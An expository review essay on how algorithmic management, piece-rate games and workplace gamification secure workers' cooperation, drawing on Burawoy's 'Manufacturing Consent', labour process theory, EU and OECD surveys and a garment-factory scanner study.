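# Consent, gamification and participation as ways of controlling work managed by algorithms

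## How software manages work, and why employers still need cooperation

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, with or without a human manager. It first spread on labour platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, whose apps match workers with customers and set the terms of the work. Employers in warehouses, shops and offices now use it too.

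At 6 p.m. on a Friday, as offices empty and restaurants fill, a ride-hailing platform needs drivers on the road. The drivers are usually contractors with no set shifts who may log off at any time, so no supervisor can order them to stay. The company can influence them only through the app. It can offer more money, point to busy areas on a map, withhold information about the next trip, count refusals and, in the end, close a driver's account.

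These tools already narrow the driver's freedom a good deal. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, summarises interviews with American drivers that Lee and colleagues published in 2015. The drivers had about 15 seconds to accept or decline a request, and one complained that the map was too zoomed in to tell in that time whether the pick-up location was worth driving to. Wood also cites a British account from 2018 in which drivers had to accept 80% of the jobs the app sent them, and the app logged them out for ten minutes if they did not accept one. They could still choose to go home, though, and a driver without that choice would look a lot like an employee.

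### What an employer buys

Ordinary employment has a similar problem, because a contract can fix the hours and the wage but not how much work will get done. Suppose a warehouse pays a picker £100 for a day. If the picker collects 400 items, each costs the warehouse 25p in wages. If the picker collects 700, each costs about 14p.

Labour process theory, which studies how employers get work out of the people they hire, starts from this gap. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces it to Karl Marx's distinction between labour power, the capacity to work that a worker sells for an agreed period, and labour, the work the worker actually does. Harry Braverman, whose 1974 book began the modern tradition, wrote that the employer buys "an undefined quality and quantity". In the same passage, which *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026) quotes at length, he added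 that the result depends on the workers' state of mind and history as well as on the machinery and the state of the firm. Theorists call this the indeterminacy of labour.

Qin and Cheon argue that employers pursue control because profit depends on turning the labour power they buy into actual labour. Andrew Friedman, writing in the 1970s, distinguished two forms of control. Under direct control, managers supervise closely and leave workers little discretion. Under responsible autonomy, they give workers some leeway and try to steer the resulting initiative towards the firm's goals. Friedman thought resistance pushed managers towards responsible autonomy, because closely supervised workers can still work slowly, badly or strictly to the rules.

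Paying drivers by the trip mostly shifts the platform's uncertainty instead of removing it. The platform doesn't pay for idle hours, but it has to worry about whether enough drivers will turn up, how long they will stay and which trips they will turn down.

### Six mechanisms

The usual framework for studying this field comes from *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research across several disciplines. *Algorithms at Work* uses the economist Richard Edwards's division of control into three parts: telling workers what to do (direction), checking how they did it (evaluation), and rewarding or punishing them (discipline). For each part, it identifies two mechanisms that employers run through software. Its examples all date from before 2020, and the apps have changed since.

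*Restricting* means showing workers only some information or allowing only some actions. Food-delivery riders could choose only among the shifts and orders that the app displayed, and they did not fully know what it left out. *Recommending* means offering suggestions meant to prompt the decision that management prefers. At one telecommunications company, a machine-learning model suggested which customers salespeople should approach. The salespeople depended on commission, could not see what the suggestions were based on and often disagreed with them, so they only pretended to comply. The employer eventually fired many of them.

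*Recording* is the continuous collection of detailed data about work. In a large warehouse, handheld scanners logged lateness and even the time workers spent searching the wrong bin. The software turned these data into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low. *Rating* turns judgements about a worker, often made by customers, into a number or a label. Care.com, a site for finding carers, gave the label "CarePro" to those who kept a high star rating and answered 75% of messages within 24 hours, and displayed their profiles more prominently.

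*Replacing* means removing workers who fall short and drawing on others ready to take their place. Upwork, a marketplace for online freelancers, closed the accounts of people who regularly bid for projects without winning them. *Rewarding* means giving more work, better pay or other advantages to workers who do what the system favours. According to a 2018 German study described by Wood, Deliveroo sorted its riders by how often they missed shifts or logged in late. Riders in the top group could book their shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, the next group from 1 p.m. and the last from 5 p.m., when the good slots might already be gone.

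Assembly lines set the pace of work long before software did, and large firms have long had rule books and promotion ladders. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ from these older forms of control because they use far more kinds of data, respond instantly, adjust to what each person does, and are hard for workers to understand.

But none of the six mechanisms closes the gap between labour power and labour. Wood collects examples of resistance, including Uber drivers who switched off driver mode in neighbourhoods they disliked and logged off to avoid long trips. Online freelancers learned when the monitoring software would take screenshots, and moved anything they wanted to hide to a second screen. The telecommunications case is perhaps the strongest evidence, because the employer had good data and the power to dismiss salespeople, used both, and still did not get them to apply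 their judgement in support of the recommendations.

Where software makes a job quick to learn, the employer can replace people cheaply and may care less whether any one of them cooperates. Wood reports that Delfanti, in a 2019 study of an Amazon warehouse in Italy, argued that algorithmic direction takes over the knowledge a worker would otherwise need and so makes unstable employment easier to run. Employers therefore need more cooperation in jobs where workers choose their own hours or use judgement that the software cannot copy.

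### Software that advises and software that acts

Some scheduling programs only suggest a rota to a shop manager, while some apps assign work on their own. Wood sorted such cases by adapting a scale that engineers devised for self-driving vehicles.

The lowest level of automation is algorithmic assistance, where managers use their own judgement throughout and can ignore what the software proposes. With partial automation, the software carries out a managerial task unless a manager steps in. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline workers all at once, and divides these by how much they depend on people. A *conditional* system needs a human manager to step in at certain moments and cannot function properly otherwise. A *high* automation system can run without intervention, though managers can overrule it. Nobody could overrule a system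 with *full* automation, and Wood found no real case of one.

In Wood's assessment, Amazon's warehouses came closest to the conditional level, while Uber, Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Foodora (another food-delivery firm) "arguably" came closest to the high level. Even these firms kept people involved in managing work. Deliveroo and Foodora employed dispatchers who watched orders in real time and fixed problems. When former drivers in Britain brought a legal claim over deactivation (losing access to the app), Uber answered that human managers had reviewed each case, although by 2021 it had not disclosed how. Firms have a legal reason to say that humans review such decisions, because EU data protection rules give people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Regulators also want the human reviewer to have real authority to disagree.

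It can be hard to tell who is making the decisions in any of these arrangements. The Percolata software can schedule shop staff automatically, but managers often used only its forecasts of customer demand and drew up the rota themselves. At Amazon in Britain, by contrast, Briken and Taylor concluded in 2018 that "management consists of executing decisions based on data analytics". A person gives the warnings there, but who gets them depends largely on the score.

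### Contractors, warehouse workers and office staff

Platforms control contractors mainly by deciding who gets the next job and on what terms. They may leave contractors fairly free to choose how they work, especially in online freelancing, where customers rate the work only after it is finished. In exchange, contractors bear the cost of slow hours and can lose work because of a poor score, even if no one has given them an order.

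A warehouse employee has a shift and a wage, but far less say over the task. In the Italian warehouse, Amazon stored goods in no order that a person could learn, so pickers depended on a handheld device to tell them where to go, which route to take and how long they had, usually about a minute per item. The device also compared their pace with a target based on workers' past rates. Wood also cites Bloodworth's 2018 account of working at a British Amazon warehouse, where software ranked the workers, and managers told the slowest tenth to speed up. Amazon had little need to persuade employees to show up, since their contracts required it, but it did need them to walk fast.

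In office work, there is less for software to direct and more for it to measure. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a short paper from the European Commission's research service, shows that automatic direction of work was most common in transport and was also high in health and manufacturing. Automatic evaluation was most common in finance, retail, hospitality and information technology, and among clerical workers.

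### How common these systems are

Estimates run from a few per cent to nine in ten, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

The highest figures come from an employer survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The survey, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and asked about 15 kinds of tool. A later OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of managers in the United States said their firm used at least one of the tools, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more.

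A firm counted if it used even one tool, including software that only collected data about workers, such as their working hours. Tools for evaluating workers were much rarer in the four European countries, at 35%. Across all six countries, 23% of managers reported software that rewards good performance and only 14% reported software that sanctions poor performance, a difference that bears directly on cooperation.

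Surveying workers gives lower numbers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents a telephone survey that the European Commission's research service ran in late 2024 and early 2025, covering 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. The main results cover employees only and count digital monitoring separately from algorithmic management.

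| What software does automatically | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|
| Sets shifts or working time | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel shifts over a low score | 7% |
| Sets the speed of work | 5% |
| Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% |

Software allocated tasks to 40% of employees in Poland but 7% in Greece. Only about 2% of EU workers were under every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. These figures could be somewhat low, because workers may not know everything their employer's software does. They are still a better guide to what workers experience than the OECD survey of managers, in which a "yes" could refer to a tool that affects a handful of staff.

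A third figure, from the European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025), falls in between. The study covers the period up to September 2023. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that it found a quarter of Europe's workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. Minotakis cites the study's forecast that adoption would grow by 3% to 6% a year.

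Online platform workers report much more digital monitoring than most employees do. In a survey by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of the online platform workers who took part reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 37% of EU employees had their working hours monitored digitally and 11% had their computer use monitored. The questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Self-employment does not explain the gap, because only 18% of self-employed people in general reported digital monitoring of their time.

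### Coercion, payment and consent

Software can keep a driver working on a Friday evening through coercion, payment or consent. Coercion threatens a loss, such as dismissal, lower pay or removal from an app, as when a driver stays out for fear of losing the account. Payment promises a gain, as when a driver stays out because fares have doubled. Consent, as the sociologist Michael Burawoy used the word, is active cooperation that people develop by taking part in the work. It does not require them to approve of the employer or sign anything. If a driver stays out to reach a private target of twenty trips and beat last week's total, consent is at least part of the reason.

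In practice, rewards and penalties are rarely easy to separate. Deliveroo's early booking slot was a reward for reliable riders, but a rider who was used to booking at 11 a.m. and then dropped to 5 p.m. would surely have called the change a penalty. The difference depends on what the rider considered normal, which the company did much to shape. Kellogg and colleagues classify both reward and punishment as discipline.

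The line between payment and coercion is also less clear when a worker needs the money. A driver with a salaried job can treat a £30 bonus as pocket money, but a driver without one may need it for rent and feel unable to turn it down. Payment and consent overlap too, since Burawoy's own example of consent was a game that factory workers built around bonus pay. Minotakis argues that consent and coercion have become harder to tell apart since the decades after the Second World War, though both still exist.

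The platform's records show that the driver was online at 6 p.m. and took eleven trips, but all three explanations predict this, so the records cannot distinguish between them. Interviews help, though people who have little choice may prefer to describe what they do as a choice. Better evidence comes from cases where one influence changes and the others stay the same. For example, researchers could compare how drivers with and without another income respond to the same bonus offer, or see whether workers keep trying to meet a target after they are no longer paid for meeting it.

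## The argument that consent keeps the labour relation going

The claim that workers' cooperation helps to keep the employment relation going began as a reply to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which had left that cooperation out. Braverman argued that managers gained control over work in the twentieth century by taking the skill out of it. Burawoy, in *The Turn to Public Sociology*, summarises Braverman's thesis as the claim that the history of monopoly capitalism, the capitalism of very large firms, was the history of the degradation of work.

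### Braverman and the loss of skill

A machinist may read a drawing, pick the tools and decide how fast to cut the metal. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", wanted an office to make those decisions and send written instructions to the shop floor. The firm could then pay someone with less training a lower wage to load the part and follow the instructions. Workers would also find it harder to dispute how long the job should take, since only the office would know. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

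Braverman's book was read well outside sociology. Burawoy reports in *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory* that trade union schools and community colleges used it as well as universities. But Braverman had deliberately set workers' consciousness aside, and critics soon returned to the subject. Some thought he had underrated resistance, because the managers in his account seemed to get whatever they planned. Burawoy thought Braverman had also missed workers' cooperation and could not explain why people with little attachment to a firm worked harder than they had to.

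Employers also have a practical reason to seek consent. Smith points out in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process* that rigid control is expensive and can backfire, so an employer may get more out of some workers by appealing to their career, creativity or goodwill.

### Control as an answer to resistance

Labour process scholars usually call Braverman's book the first wave of their field and the replies of the late 1970s and 1980s the second. Andrew Friedman's *Industry and Labour* (1977) distinguished direct control from responsible autonomy. Friedman treated these as strategies that an employer could use at the same time, rather than as stages that an economy passes through. An employer could give leeway to workers who would be hard to replace and watch the rest closely.

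In *Contested Terrain* (1979), Richard Edwards argued that managers changed their methods of control in the course of the daily dispute over how much work makes up a fair day's work. *The Anatomy of Work*, Heron's (1982) review of four books on the subject, sets out the three methods Edwards distinguished, which Kellogg and colleagues later applied to software. Under *simple* control, a boss gives orders in person. *Technical* control builds the pace of work into the machinery. *Bureaucratic* control works through written rules, job definitions and promotion ladders, so a warning seems to come from the rules rather than from the foreman personally.

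Edwards tied each method to its own labour market and argued that the resulting divisions had weakened the American working class. Heron doubts Edwards's dates. Textile mills had technical control well before 1900, and North American railways had bureaucratic control in the 1850s, whereas Edwards says it took over in the 1940s. Heron also objects to Edwards's main example of a bureaucratic firm, Kodak, which had no union. Elsewhere, workers had fought hard in the 1930s and 1940s to force bureaucratic rules on employers, as protection against the personal tyranny of foremen.

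Smith notes that researchers now tend to see several kinds of control existing side by side. An Amazon picker who follows a handheld device and gets a written warning for a low score is under technical and bureaucratic control at once.

Machines and rules can explain why people do what the firm requires. They are less help in explaining why anyone does more.

### The machine shop

In 1974 Burawoy took a job as a machine operator at an Allis-Chalmers engine plant in Chicago, which he called "Allied" in print. Another sociologist, Donald Roy, happened to have worked in the same shop and studied it in 1944–45, so Burawoy could compare the two periods. In the Social Science Space interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he recalled that industrial sociologists had always asked why workers held back. On the shop floor, he was struck by the opposite question, "why were people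 working so hard?"

The company set an output standard for each job in the shop, which counted as 100%, and paid operators extra for anything above it. Those who fell short still received their base pay. Machinists called reaching a level that earned the extra money "making out". Burawoy, quoted by Minotakis, writes that the targets varied with the job, the machine and the operator's experience. Some operators were content with 125%, while others were in a foul mood if they missed 140%. By common understanding, nobody handed in more than 140%.

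This gave operators something to plan the shift around. They learned which jobs had generous standards, where to save time and when it was not worth trying. Their tactics often broke the official rules on how to do the work, but foremen tolerated this and sometimes helped because they wanted the parts. Burawoy gained full acceptance in the shop's social life only after he could make out as well as the best operators.

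### The piece-rate game in numbers

The pay rule can be written in one line:

Pay = base pay × the larger of 1 and (output ÷ standard)

In this invented example, base pay is $80 a shift and the standard is 100 parts. Each part adds $1.30 in value after the cost of materials, and the machine costs $20 a shift to run.

| Output, as % of standard | Worker's pay | Wage cost per part | Left for the employer |
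|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $80 | $1.00 | $4 |
| 100% | $80 | $0.80 | $30 |
| 125% | $100 | $0.80 | $42.50 |
| 140% | $112 | $0.80 | $50 |

Pay is flat below the standard of 100 parts. An operator who makes 80 parts earns the same as one who makes 40, so an operator who thinks 100 is impossible has good reason to take it easy. Minotakis reports that the machinists restricted output when they thought a rate was untenable. The game begins above the standard, where each further part earns the worker 80 cents.

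The 140% ceiling makes sense because management can raise the standard. Suppose an operator hands in 180 parts and earns $144. Management concludes that the job is easier than it thought and raises the standard to 130. Now 140 parts pay about $86 instead of $112, and it takes 182 parts to earn $112. The operator gained $32 on one shift but loses $26 on every later shift at 140 parts. Everyone else who works on that job takes the same loss, so they had good reason to pressure anyone who went too fast.

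### Promotion ladders and the "internal state"

Burawoy thought the game worked alongside the plant's internal labour market, in which the firm offered vacancies to its own employees before it looked outside. A machinist who disliked a job or a foreman could apply for another post in the plant instead of quarrelling or quitting. Seniority rules and pensions rewarded those who stayed, giving them an interest in the company's survival.

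Burawoy called the plant's procedures for bargaining and handling grievances the "internal state". If a worker believed a foreman had broken the union contract, the union could take up the case and argue with management over what the contract said. Workers in such a plant had rights somewhat like those of citizens, which Burawoy called "industrial citizenship". But the contract also bound the workers, and the union had to make sure they kept to it. He thought this made the union a mostly conservative force, because it turned a dispute over who should run the plant into a dispute over whether someone had followed the rules.

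Heron observes that the internal labour market and the internal state together largely overlap with Edwards's bureaucratic control. Burawoy added a theory of what workers do inside such a system and how their activity sustains it.

### Five claims about consent

The argument runs as follows:

1. The worker's pay is partly safe from low effort, so the threat of losing it cannot explain hard work.
2. Workers have choices on the job that are real, though limited.
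3. By playing within those limits, they commit themselves to the rules.
4. The game redirects conflict with management into rivalry among workers.
5. The employer secures a surplus, the value that workers add beyond what they receive in wages, and the workers lose sight of it.

The first claim rests on the wage floor. An operator who earns the same $80 for making 80 parts or 100 has no financial reason to make 100, and by the 1970s unions had made jobs more secure. Burawoy wrote that as wages came to depend less on each person's effort, "coercion must be supplemented by the organization of consent".

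Heron replies that people come to work out of necessity, because they need their wages to live, and that Burawoy is far too quick to dismiss this. That is surely right about why people hold a job, but it is weaker as a point about effort, because the need for a wage doesn't explain why the machinist pushes on from 100% to 140%.

A simpler explanation for the extra effort is the bonus, which raises pay by 40% in the invented example. Burawoy knew this but argued that the play, which relieved boredom and gave a sense of accomplishment, did more than the money to bring the interests of workers and managers together. He may have been right about his own shift. But everyone in the one shop he studied at Allied had both the game and the bonus, so he could not determine how much each contributed.

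The second claim concerns choice. Burawoy wrote that modern work presents people with real choices, "however narrowly confined these choices might be", and that consent comes from taking part in choosing. Heron thinks the comparison with games fails on choice, because people play hockey or checkers for enjoyment and can stop. He writes that by the end of the book one is tempted to ask what else Burawoy thought the workers might do.

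That question is hard to dismiss. If the alternative to making out was eight hours of tedium for less money, an observer can infer little about how machinists regarded their employer from the fact that they played the game. Still, they could coast at base pay on a bad job, and sometimes did, which is an option many workers lack.

### Whether playing means accepting the rules

The argument depends mainly on the third claim. Burawoy thought that nobody can play a game and question its rules at the same time. A machinist calculating how to reach 140% by the end of the shift takes the standard, the machine and the company's ownership of both as given. Consent in this sense lies in what people do. Salzinger (2001) explains in *Manufacturing the Ungendered Subject* that Burawoy carefully distinguished it from legitimacy, which he regarded as a state of mind.

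Heron grants that the game is a compelling metaphor and that Burawoy describes it in fascinating detail, but finds no proof in the observations that the game was what held the workers back. Workers can be absorbed in a game during a shift without accepting its rules throughout their working lives. Chess players take the rules as given during a match, and some sit on committees that change them. Union members at Allied could likewise pursue a bonus all week and vote at the weekend to fight over piece rates.

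Burawoy's method made this gap difficult to close. He held that what workers say about their behaviour is not a reliable guide to what they do, so he concentrated on practices. Salzinger sees benefits in this approach, because it let him distinguish bravado from resistance. But she argues that he still relied on assumptions about what the work meant to people, above all that they came to it as makers of things and not, for example, as men. Because he took these meanings from theory instead of investigating them, he would have found it hard to notice contrary evidence.

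### Rivalry, solidarity and the union

The claim that the game set workers against each other has better support. Operators depended on auxiliary workers and lost bonus money every minute they waited for a tool or a load of metal. They got angry at whoever was holding them up, even if the real cause was that management had hired too few people. Operators also competed for the machines and jobs on which it was easiest to make out.

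But the 140% limit does not fit this picture well. It protects everyone's piece rate, and workers enforce it against colleagues who are tempted to exceed it, which makes it a form of solidarity against management. Minotakis describes the policing of fast workers as part of a shift in antagonism from management to fellow workers, but it can just as easily be read as the action of a small, unofficial trade union. Dan Clawson and Richard Fantasia made a similar objection in their 1983 review essay *Beyond Burawoy*, arguing that conflict and consent exist together on the shop floor, often in the same practice, and that Burawoy had overemphasised consent.

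Heron also objects to Burawoy's point of comparison. Burawoy argued that promotion by seniority encouraged workers to compete as individuals. But before the union, jobs had often gone to the foreman's favourites, and competing for a foreman's favour is hardly more collective. Roy's study dates from 1944–45, after the union had arrived, so comparing it with the 1970s cannot show whether the union's rules made the plant more or less individualistic. Heron adds that the workers' collective power kept the seniority system in place.

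### A surplus that workers do not see

Burawoy concluded that the game helps to secure the surplus and to obscure it. He explained why this is needed by contrasting capitalism with feudalism. A serf who worked some days on a family plot and other days on the lord's land could see exactly which labour went to the lord. A factory wage seems to pay for the whole shift, so workers cannot see which part of their labour goes to the owner. In *Conflict and control in the contemporary workplace*, Edwards (2022), not the Edwards who wrote *Contested Terrain*, stresses that Burawoy went to great lengths to ground his ethnography in a theory of what is specific to capitalist work.

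The invented figures show how the concealment could happen. When output rises from 100% to 140%, the worker sees $32 more in the pay packet. The employer's share also rises, by $20, but nothing on the shop floor shows this, so the worker thinks about whether the day went well or badly and not about the employer's gain.

This is a plausible account of what people think about at work. It is less clear whether they stop knowing that the company profits from them, and Heron asks whether this way of adapting to oppressive work "really obliterate[s] all other consciousness". Workers whose union bargains over wages presumably have some idea that the company keeps part of what they produce. They might know it perfectly well, see no practical way to change it and get on with making out.

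### Gender, race and life outside the plant

Burawoy wanted to show that consent came from the organisation of work and not from what people brought from home, school or church, so he tested whether the output of 185 workers in the shop varied with their seniority, experience, race, age, marital status and education. Using regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, he found only minor differences. He concluded that outside influences did affect how operators responded to the work, "although within narrow limits".

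Heron thinks even this concession is seriously damaging, since one of the clearest differences was between younger and older workers. The comparison also has a statistical problem, because operators could hand in no more than 140%, so a keener or faster group would have had little room to stand out. If everyone respected that ceiling, recorded output would probably differ only slightly, whatever the operators' backgrounds.

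The sample contained too few women to compare them with men. This is a large gap in a theory about games, because boys learn competitive sportsmanship in school yards long before they enter a factory. Heron points to studies of women on piecework in a collection that Andrew Zimbalist edited in 1979. They report none of the pride in physical prowess that Burawoy saw. If those studies are right, the same pay system may produce the game in some workforces but not in others.

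Salzinger goes further and says that Burawoy had few tools for recognising any power on the shop floor except class. She argues that gender and race can be part of how a firm organises production, not just something workers bring with them. On this point, she finds his appendix on Zambia, where he treated race as part of the structure of work, far more convincing than the main text. Despite the omission, she still accepts the book's central insight that people's sense of themselves matters to production and changes with how the work is set up.

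The gap concerned Burawoy too. Tuğal (2025) notes in *The "bloody brilliant" sociologist's unfinalized heresy* that Burawoy wrote extensively on race and colonialism in his last years.

### Despotic and hegemonic regimes

In *The Politics of Production* (1985), Burawoy compared what he called factory regimes to find out why consent mattered more in some times and places than in others, which a study of a single machine shop could not show. He explained these regimes by the work process, competition between firms, how workers support themselves and the role of the state.

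In a *despotic* regime, coercion prevails over consent. Workers in an early textile mill had little to live on except their wages, and neither a union nor the law did much to restrain the employer, who could threaten to dismiss them. Consent prevails in a *hegemonic* regime, such as the one at Allied, though coercion stays in the background. Burawoy took the term from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who used "hegemony" for rule that depends more on consent than on force. In such a regime, unemployment insurance and labour law make dismissal less frightening and harder to carry out, so the employer has to persuade workers to cooperate.

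Burawoy used the term *hegemonic despotism* for what he saw emerging in the 1980s. Grievance procedures and bargaining remain, but the company can now threaten to move. For example, a firm might tell 500 workers that it will shift production abroad unless they accept a 10% pay cut. No foreman is bullying them, and they may even vote on the offer, but they still fear for the whole plant rather than one person's job. Smith describes companies doing the same in more recent capitalism, using the threat of closure to win concessions from both workers and governments.

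These are ideal types, simplified models to compare real workplaces with. *Workplace regimes*, an article that defends Burawoy's approach, places them on a continuum between coercion and legitimation. This helps describe mixed cases, but it implies that more coercion means less legitimation, and a workplace could have a lot of both.

### Burawoy's second thoughts

The conditions that had made Allied hegemonic were already weakening when Burawoy worked there. His later account in *The Turn to Public Sociology* dates the start of an economic and then political assault on American labour to 1974, also a year of major recession. McIntyre, in *Marxian Labor Process Theory since Braverman*, traces this weakening to the end of the post-war boom, when international competition began to threaten the welfare state and the internal rules of the factory.

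By 2012 Burawoy had acknowledged, in a passage that Minotakis quotes, that he "did not anticipate the political offensive against labor". He was referring to President Reagan's dismissal of striking air-traffic controllers in 1981 and his appointments to the National Labor Relations Board, which gave the board a pro-management majority.

In *Manufacturing Consent revisited*, Burawoy (2012) also criticised his original research method. He recommended an "extended case method", in which the researcher follows workers' histories, changes in markets and the role of the state as well as events on the shop floor. He pointed to newer research on gender, domestic labour, migrants and services, and suggested that struggles were shifting from exploitation at work towards commodification, which turns things such as land, water and knowledge into goods for sale.

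This concedes that the theory applies much less widely. Its account of how consent arises in a secure, unionised plant can still be correct even if such plants become rare. But the wage floor was the first step of the argument. Where it disappears, as it has for many drivers and couriers, explaining hard work by consent requires a new argument that doesn't depend on it.

### What later researchers kept

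Burawoy's critics took different approaches. David Knights and Hugh Willmott, whose 1989 critique Salzinger draws on, wanted more attention to workers' identities. Others reduced the theory to a few claims that people with different politics could share. McIntyre associates this "core theory" with the International Labour Process Conference, which has met in one form or another since 1982. Accounts of the field generally treat these debates as later waves but differ on where each wave begins and ends.

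Smith's version of the core includes employers' constant need to control work, by whatever means, and a conflict of interest between employer and worker that does not depend on their attitudes. The two can get on well and still want different things from the same hour of work. Researchers call this structured antagonism. It matters for arguments about consent because, if conflict is built into the relation, workers' cooperation does not prove that the conflict has gone away.

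Some Marxists thought the trimming went too far. *Defending Marx and Braverman* argues that the debate hardened into a new orthodoxy with no connection to class analysis. This criticism matters here because Burawoy thought games helped capitalism to last as well as making people work harder, and the slimmer theory barely addresses how they help capitalism to last.

### What would count against consent

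As it stands, Burawoy's argument fits almost anything machinists do or say, and a theory has to rule something out to be worth testing. If machinists work hard, they are consenting. If they break the rules to make out, that is part of the game, and if they curse the company, their words are no guide to their conduct.

The argument can be tested as it applies to effort. If a plant scrapped the bonus but kept the standards, and many operators still aimed for 125%, the game would be motivating them independently of the bonus. The reverse experiment would remove the wage floor and keep the bonus. If output then rose sharply on the tight jobs, where operators used to hold back effort, that would be a sign of coercion.

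Comparisons between plants can address the same question if the work is similar enough. Burawoy (1985), in *Mythologies of Work*, complained that studies of capitalist and state socialist firms had generally failed to compare like with like. He compared an American firm with a Hungarian one. This design is stronger than studying one shop at one time because the researcher can ask whether similar work produces similar behaviour under different economic rules.

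The claim that the game hides the surplus needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers would have to ask machinists what they think the company makes from their work, and ask similar workers on a flat hourly wage the same questions. If the machinists understood the surplus as well as the hourly workers did, the game would not be hiding much. Burawoy distrusted such answers, but researchers cannot find out what workers fail to see without asking them questions.

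Burawoy's largest claim, that consent keeps the whole relation going, can be checked against what workers do, which he preferred as evidence to what they say. The relevant actions include absenteeism, resignations and wildcat strikes (strikes without the union's approval), but Heron notes that *Manufacturing Consent* contains little about any of them. A shop where operators made out every day, but also stayed away in large numbers and walked out without warning, would have the game but very little of the acquiescence that Burawoy thought it produced.

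## Points, badges, levels and leaderboards

The machinists at Allied made their own game out of a pay rule. In gamification, management designs game elements, usually points, badges, levels or leaderboards, and adds them to the work. Employee-of-the-month awards long predate apps, but a firm whose software already records every task can score each one at almost no extra cost. Deterding (2018), in *Gamification in Management*, calls any tracked behaviour "a game in waiting: just add goals and feedback".

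Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) attributes much of the gamification on labour platforms to the fact that platforms cannot set hours or output targets for contractors. This can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon sets both for its warehouse employees and has also given them games.

### The parts of a gamified system

A gamified system starts from a *recorded action*, something software can detect, such as a scan or a finished trip. Workers put more effort into the actions that count, which is a problem if part of the job isn't recorded. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and found mismatches between the labour the system tracked and the labour people put in. Someone then had to resolve these mismatches.

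The *score* turns actions into a number and sets how much each action is worth. Extra points for Friday evening trips can lead drivers to work then without being ordered to. But people can raise a score without doing the job better. As an example, the games scholar Jesper Juul told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, about American lenders before the 2008 crash, whose staff earned bonuses for the number of loans they approved, good or bad.

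The *display* shows the score soon enough for the worker to act on it. Someone who sees at three o'clock that the day's score is low can still catch up by five. But if the score leaves out what the worker is proud of, showing it constantly may do more harm than good.

*Comparison with others* gives people a goal. Knowledge at Wharton describes work by the psychologist Richard Landers, who found that people who see a leaderboard try to reach the top even if nobody tells them to. A leaderboard is less likely to help the person in 35th place out of 40. The game designer Jane McGonigal told the *Washington Post* (Bensinger 2019, *‘MissionRacer’*) that competition stops being fun once workers fall behind their colleagues, and can then backfire.

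The reward may be a badge, a bottle of champagne or better-paid work. A badge costs almost nothing but motivates workers only while they care about it. Better-paid work gives even workers who dislike the game a reason to play, so it is harder to tell whether they consent to the game or play for the money.

Finally, the *data go back to management*. Whitson's *Gaming the Quantified Self* describes gamification as rooted in surveillance, because it collects large amounts of data about people and reduces them to progress bars and charts. Managers can use the same data to raise targets. Gabe Zichermann, a gamification consultant, told Bensinger that a gold star for resolving 20 customer complaints might later require 22 or 25, perhaps without the worker noticing. At 25, the worker does a quarter more work for the same star. The machinists could guard against higher targets with their 140% ceiling,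 but a scanner that records every item as it passes makes such concealment much harder.

### Output counters in an Indian garment factory

Most company games change several of these parts at once, so it is hard to tell which one matters. Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, studied an unusually clean case in which workers got a record, a score and a display but no prize or ranking.

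The factory made men's suits on twelve production lines. In late 2012 it put electronic scanners on two of its nine trouser lines and one of its three jacket lines. Before working on a garment, each worker scanned its tag, and a small screen showed the number of pieces finished and the worker's efficiency, which the factory defined as:

Efficiency = standard minutes for the job ÷ minutes taken

A job rated at 30 minutes that takes 50 therefore scores 60%. The factory had used such targets before, but workers had been unable to follow their own progress through the day. The factory continued to pay everyone a fixed daily wage. Supervisors could see the data only on a computer on another floor, and ignored it. Nobody had ever downloaded the individual records before the researchers asked for them.

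The researchers compared the change on lines with scanners to the change on similar lines without them, using daily data from 2009 to 2014.

| Average efficiency | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers, with scanners | 64.2% | 73.0% |
| Trousers, without | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Jackets, with scanners | 68.8% | 63.9% |
| Jackets, without | 57.5% | 62.1% |

The scanners raised efficiency on the trouser lines by 8.1 percentage points relative to the other lines, or about an eighth more output, but lowered it on the jacket line by 9.4 points. The average effect across all lines was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

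Ranganathan and Benson attribute the difference to the complexity of the work. Trouser workers saw their jobs as routine and accepted the number of pieces as a fair measure. Many aimed for 100%, although the engineers expected only 80%. "Today if I do 80 percent, then tomorrow I try for 81 percent," one said. Jacket workers saw their work as a craft in which a single wrinkle could spoil a piece. They resented a count that didn't measure quality, and one complained of being reduced to a number.

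Only one jacket line had scanners, which is weak evidence for a general claim about complex work, so the researchers also compared jobs within the trouser lines. Efficiency rose by about 5 points on the simpler operations and fell by about 4 on the most complex ones. The rise was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the pattern is the same, and it can't be due to some other difference between jackets and trousers.

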